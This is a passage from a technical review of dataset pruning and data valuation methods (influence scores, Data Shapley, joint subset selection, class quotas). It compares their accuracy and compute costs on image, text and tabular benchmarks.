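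Liu and Han measured running time on a single machine. They compared 11 methods, including EL2N, forgetting, Herding and two forms of random selection, but no influence or output-change score. They set eight time budgets on CIFAR-10 and eight on Tiny-ImageNet, and let each method use its best tested combination of subset size and number of passes. Random sampling or training on all the data did best at all 16 budgets. At budgets long enough to run any of the more elaborate methods, the best of them was 0.2 to 7.1 points behind.

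On ImageNet, with about 18 hours of processor time, training on the full dataset for fewer passes reached 66.2% accuracy, compared with 65.8% for a random subset and 64.1% for Herding. Choosing images with Herding took almost five and a half hours before training began. Nearly all of that time goes on examining the whole dataset, so keeping fewer images hardly reduces it.

Selection looks better when subset size is the only constraint. With 10% of Tiny-ImageNet, Herding beat random selection by 3.9 points but took 2.65 times as long. Training on a random 14% would have matched its accuracy, and Herding's selection time would have been long enough to train on a random 30%.

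The same conversion gives a more favourable result for the figures from *Distill on a Diet*. In ordinary training on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, its chosen half was about as useful as a random 80%. The method would therefore save compute in a single run if scoring took less compute than training on the extra 30%, provided that smaller subsets train for fewer steps. In the paper's distillation experiments, every student trained for the same number of steps, so the smaller subsets improved accuracy without shortening training.

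A separate test in the paper measured how long the pruned runs took to exceed the final accuracy of a student trained on all the data. Including pruning time, they took 81% of the full training time on CIFAR-10, 85% on CIFAR-100 and 92% on ImageNet. Full-data training was not stopped early in the same way, even though a shortened full-data schedule performed best in Liu and Han's ImageNet comparison.

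The paper also compares students on ImageNet after half the usual number of steps. With half the images, the chosen subset gave 60.7% and a random one 57.1%, while the full dataset gave 57.2%. But the full-data student reached 73.5% by the end of normal training. This large late rise suggests that the experimenters stopped partway through the usual learning-rate schedule instead of compressing it. Stopping early would have put all the students at a disadvantage, so the comparison with random selection is still fair, apart from the extra compute needed for scoring.

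For the RNA models, scoring takes more computation than the training it is meant to shorten. Computing a gradient for each of 23 million sequences takes about as much work as one training pass over them, while ten passes over 200,000 sequences process only two million. The random subset of two million sequences is therefore a fairer comparison, since ten passes over it would process 20 million. The version with bands still beat that subset on all three tasks for which Wu and colleagues report its results: type of RNA, chemical modifications and gene-editing efficiency. However, the scores also require a trained RNA-FM, which took eight A100 processors 30 days to train. Pruning of this kind can therefore reduce the computation needed to train later models, but not the first one.

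F-SI needs no trained network, but the exact method takes little computation only on datasets that also take little to train on. For the 1,000 fours and nines, 2,000 training passes through 800,000 weights take roughly three trillion multiplications. Computing the kernels takes at most 20 billion and the deletions a few billion more, so one round of scoring takes around a hundredth of the computation of a single training run. With all 60,000 MNIST images and ten outputs, the deletions alone would take about a hundred times as much computation as training the same network for 2,000 passes.

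Some newer methods reduce the computation needed to select examples. Schuller and Ganacim's method uses no labels or training. It divides the dataset into equal blocks, swaps examples between blocks so that the members of each block lie far apart, and then picks one block at random. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of face photographs, this matched or beat random selection at every subset size they tried.

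*Distill on a Diet* tested a way to get influence scores with less computation, using an ordinary ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet. With half of CIFAR-100 removed, the subset chosen with these scores gave 74.8% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for scores from a network trained on CIFAR-100 itself and 71.0% for random selection.

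## Redundant groups and scores for whole subsets

Leave-one-out scores measure only what an example contributes that the other examples don't. Copies of a rare image can therefore all score low, and pruning by score can delete every one of them, even though the rest of the dataset may not be able to replace them.

*Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) illustrates this with eight training points in four clusters of 3, 2, 2 and 1. A small network classifies a cluster's test points correctly as long as at least one training point from that cluster remains, so only the lone point gets a positive leave-one-out score and the other seven get zero. Deleting four of those seven at random leaves 3.3 clusters represented on average, only slightly better than the 3.0 left after deleting four of all eight at random. The worst choice leaves only two clusters, whereas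 keeping one point per cluster also deletes four points but preserves all four clusters.

An example's importance depends on what else stays in the dataset. Freese and Theunissen saw this when they ranked real images by forgetting and EL2N scores. With clean labels and moderate pruning, it made little difference which end of the ranking they deleted first, and neither end was needed while the other remained. At extreme pruning rates, random removal worked better than pruning by score. They attribute this to redundancy, because pruning by score deletes nearly all the easy, similar examples early, while random removal keeps some of them even when few examples are left.

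With 30% of the labels wrong, reversing the ranking prevented the collapse in accuracy because it removed the errors first. Those errors were artificial and the datasets were small, so the ranking may not separate real mistakes from correct labels as well in a large dataset.

### Why group effects don't add up

Let δᵢ be the shift in a validation output when example i goes. If the shifts simply added, removing examples i and j together would give an output change of

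average of (δᵢ + δⱼ)² = average of δᵢ² + average of δⱼ² + 2 × average of δᵢδⱼ

The δᵢ² and δⱼ² terms are the examples' own scores. The remaining term is positive if the two removals change the outputs in the same direction and negative if they change them in opposite directions. Single-example scores contain no information about this term.

The shifts don't simply add either. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the data for a linear regression contain c copies of an example, each with leverage h, removing all the copies shifts a prediction by c(1 − h) / (1 − ch) times as much as removing one. For the two identical points in the three-point regression, the factor is 2.5, so the output change, which is squared, is 6.25 times as large. The factor has no upper limit and becomes very large when the copies are almost the only examples that determine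 some part of the fit. Hu and colleagues call this effect amplification.

In cancellation, removing a further example undoes some of the effect of removing the others. Suppose we fit f(x) = wx to the points (1, 1), (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 0), which gives w = 1. Removing (1, 2) lowers w to 0.667 and removing (1, 0) raises it to 1.333, so these two points have the highest scores in the dataset. But removing both leaves w at 1, so they are redundant as a pair.

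Hu and colleagues studied how to find the k examples whose removal changes a chosen prediction the most. Nobody can check every subset, since there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 examples from 1,000. The usual shortcut is to take the k examples with the largest individual effects. Hu and colleagues prove that this shortcut can fail even in linear regression with exact individual effects, because it overlooks duplicates that matter only when removed together and can choose examples whose effects cancel. Pruning looks for a subset whose removal changes little, but adding up individual scores misjudges those subsets for the same reasons.

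Popular accuracy tests can hide the problem. The linear datamodeling score, a common benchmark based on retraining with random subsets, adds up the scores of the examples in each subset. Hu and colleagues point out that a method could do well on it by fitting the additive assumption. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) builds in that assumption by training with a term that encourages the effects of examples to add up.

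### Scoring again after each removal

A simple remedy is to delete one example, refit the model, score the remaining examples and repeat. In the four-cluster case this keeps every cluster, because the last point in a cluster gets a positive score once its neighbours have been deleted. Harutyunyan and colleagues also got better results when they rescored their fours and nines between removals.

Hu and colleagues tested the same procedure for finding influential subsets, removing the highest-scoring example at each step. They used linear regression on concrete strength data, logistic regression on tabular waveform data, and a small network on MNIST. At every subset size they tried, rescoring found subsets with more influence than those found by a single ranking. They also prove that rescoring finds the best pair in their cancellation setting if that pair includes the most influential single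 point.

However, the procedure can't undo a choice. Suppose two copies of one point shift a prediction by 1 each but by 5 together, which happens when each copy has a leverage of 0.375. Two other points shift it by 1.5 each and by about 3 together. The procedure first chooses one of the points with an effect of 1.5, so it can no longer choose the pair with an effect of 5.

Rescoring also requires a round of refitting for every deletion. Hu and colleagues averaged over five training runs for the network, which multiplies the work by five. Deleting in batches reduces the number of rounds, but two duplicates can then be deleted in the same batch.

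### Averaging over random subsets

Another approach is to measure an example's effect in training sets of every size, so that its duplicates are sometimes absent. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, did this with Data Shapley, a score that they adapted from a rule in game theory for sharing a reward fairly among people who cooperate. Put the examples in a random order, add them to the training set one at a time, and record how much performance V rises when example i arrives:

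φᵢ = average over orderings of [ V(examples before i, plus i) − V(examples before i) ]

Of two identical examples, each arrives before the other half the time, so they share the credit equally instead of both getting zero.

One ordering of 1,000 examples can take 1,000 training runs, about as many as leave-one-out removal takes for the whole dataset. Estimating the average takes many orderings. To save time, Ghorbani and Zou stopped adding examples once performance came close to that of the full dataset, and counted the rest as contributing nothing. They also tried a faster version that makes a single training pass, with one gradient step per example.

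The main test of Data Shapley used models that predicted breast and skin cancer from the records of 1,000 patients for each disease. Removing patients from the training data, starting with the lowest-valued, improved accuracy on held-out patients. In tests with planted label errors, Data Shapley needed fewer inspections to find them than leave-one-out scores, which did no better than random inspection on two of the three models.

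Scores that divide credit fairly can still give a poor order for deletion. In the cluster example, Brajovic and colleagues show that each point's value is its cluster's total value divided by the number of points in it. If the clusters matter equally, the three points in the largest cluster have the lowest values. Deleting the four lowest-valued points then removes that whole cluster and leaves three clusters, no better than the average for random deletion. If the test set has the same cluster proportions as the training set, all eight points get the same value and the ranking is arbitrary.

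*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three data owners and a test set drawn equally from sources A, B and C. In the first case, each owner holds a different source. In the second, owners 1 and 2 both hold A and B, and owner 3 holds C. Every owner's Shapley value is 1/3 in both cases, but keeping owners 1 and 3 gives a performance of 2/3 in the first and 1 in the second. The values alone therefore aren't enough to choose the best pair. Leave-one-out scores do differ between the two cases, but in the second they are zero for owners 1 and 2, even though removing both would reduce performance to 1/3.

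Wang and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about how performance depends on the training set, no rule that uses only Shapley values can reliably outperform guessing when choosing the better of two subsets. The same worst-case result holds for leave-one-out scores. They also show that the highest Shapley values pick out the best subset if replacing a bad example with a clean one never reduces performance and we keep exactly as many examples as are clean.

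Their experiments with logistic regression fit this. On clean data, choosing examples by Shapley value was at best slightly better than random selection, and sometimes worse. With many flipped labels, it matched or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets. They measured performance on the same validation set used to compute the values, which favours Data Shapley. Even so, its advantage seems to come mostly from avoiding bad examples rather than choosing well among good ones.

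### Judging the subset as a whole

Yang's *Dataset Pruning* evaluates whole subsets instead of ranking individual examples. The method uses an influence function to estimate how removing each example would change the weights, adds these changes as vectors, and looks for the largest subset whose total change has length at most ε, a chosen bound. It can therefore remove two examples that pull the weights in opposite directions, even if removing either one alone would have a large effect.

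At a minimum of the training loss without weight decay, all the gradients sum to zero, so the estimated weight changes do too, and the largest subset within any bound is the entire dataset. The vector sum allows for cancellation, but it does not account for how effects grow as the remaining data constrain the weights less. Yang's main comparisons avoid the extreme case by fixing the number of examples to remove and minimising the length of the total change.

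To make the search manageable, Yang computed influence only for the network's last layer and used simulated annealing, a search method that tries changes and at first accepts some that make the result worse. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the joint method beat removing the examples with the smallest individual influence. Forgetting and EL2N came close to the joint method at low pruning rates but fell behind as more images were removed.

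Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, build a subset by adding examples one at a time. Each candidate's score combines its estimated effect on the validation loss with a penalty for overlapping with the examples already chosen. The overlap between examples i and j is

κ(i, j) = uᵢᵀ H_val uⱼ

where uᵢ is the influence-function estimate of the weight change from example i and H_val is the curvature of the validation loss. For a linearised network with squared error, this is the cross term in the output change, up to a constant. In logistic regression, similar inputs with the same label have a positive overlap, so the second adds less. Similar inputs with different labels have a negative one, because together they help to locate the boundary between the classes. Once the weight changes are available, each step takes only a few inner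 products per candidate.

Without the penalty, the highest-scoring subsets of MNIST and FashionMNIST did worse than random ones, and the small subsets came from only a few classes. With it, the subsets did better than random ones and had about the same mix of classes. The penalty also helped when Heo and colleagues chose 5% of about 270,000 examples for tuning the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The average result over seven tasks was 66.9 with the penalty, 57.3 without it and 63.0 for random selection.

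### Selecting from a matrix of effects

Brajovic and colleagues keep the full matrix T, in which Tᵢⱼ is the effect of training example i on validation input j. Averaging over the validation set would lose the information about whether two training examples help with the same inputs or different ones. To estimate T, they train 5,000 models, each on a random 3% of the data, and compare how often models trained with and without example i classify input j correctly. With so little data per model, an example's duplicates are usually absent, so they don't hide its effect.

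The next step is to choose a fixed number of examples. With its two goals weighted equally, the method maximises

Σⱼ min( b, Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ )

where i runs over the chosen examples and b limits the credit for any one validation input. Once an input has reached the limit, further examples that help with it earn nothing, so the selection moves on to other inputs. In the cluster example, a suitable limit keeps at least one point per cluster whenever there are enough places. The researchers solve an approximate version by linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a total under constraints.

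They tested the method on six datasets with 1,000 training examples each. The table gives the accuracy in per cent after keeping only 50 examples. Nomao, Pol and Adult are tabular datasets, while IMDB and BBC are text datasets. Data Banzhaf is a relative of Data Shapley that gives every subset equal weight. The joint-influence column shows results for their adaptation of Yang's method.

| Dataset | Matrix with limit | Joint influence | Data Banzhaf | Random |
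|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nomao | 83.3 | 80.8 | 66.4 | 78.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 33.2 | 31.5 |
| Pol | 75.2 | 35.0 | 55.7 | 66.8 |
| IMDB | 78.2 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 67.5 |
| Adult | 70.2 | 67.8 | 59.1 | 65.5 |
| BBC | 93.3 | 83.6 | 80.1 | 84.9 |

The advantage was much smaller with 300 examples. On CIFAR-10 the method scored 59.8% and random selection 57.3%, while on Nomao the method was a point behind. It took under two minutes per dataset, compared with about six hours for joint influence, but the datasets were small and each model was trained on only about 30 examples. For ImageNet, Brajovic and colleagues estimate that the full matrix would take up about 250 gigabytes.

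The best subset also changed with the number of examples kept. Fewer than one example in 200 was regularly chosen at all six sizes tested, from 5% to 30% of the data. A single ranking can't reproduce these choices, because each smaller subset it gives lies entirely inside the larger ones.

### Quotas and diversity rules

Stratified sampling, a much simpler method, can also prevent some of these failures. It gives each class a quota and draws at random within it, so no class can disappear. Combining quotas with influence scores might have repaired much of the damage in Heo and colleagues' test without the penalty, but they didn't try it. Better class balance probably doesn't explain the gain over random selection, though, since random subsets already had a good mix of classes. The same is true of CIFAR-10 in the table, where 50 random images miss any given class only about once in 200 draws.

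Yang makes a more direct comparison, in which each method selected 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 from each class, and 720 network designs were trained on them to find the best. Because every method had the same class quotas, the random baseline was effectively stratified sampling. After training on the full dataset, the designs found with random selection reached 79.4% accuracy, compared with 80.1% for herding, 85.7% for joint influence and 85.9% for a search using all the data. For very small subsets of clean data, a good joint method can therefore do much better than class quotas alone.

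Quotas are more useful when the goal is to protect the worst-served class. *RCAP* (Hassan, Khare and Paik, 2026) sets each class's quota in proportion to √(pE), where p is the class's share of the data and E is its total loss. If two classes are the same size and one has four times the loss, it gets twice as many places. Within each class, the method samples at random but favours examples with a high loss. In tests on six datasets, it had better worst-group accuracy than the methods it was compared with, which included one designed to cover the data distribution and another with class quotas. But it draws a new subset for every pass, so a network trained on 10% of the data at a time can see far more than 10% over the whole run. This saves training time but doesn't produce a smaller dataset to keep.

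Spreading a selection over the inputs, as Schuller and Ganacim did with good results, makes most sense when computing scores would take too long. But variety can be the wrong aim when the test is narrow. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Heo and colleagues' method scored 52.7%, while choosing the training examples most similar to the test problems gave about 58%.
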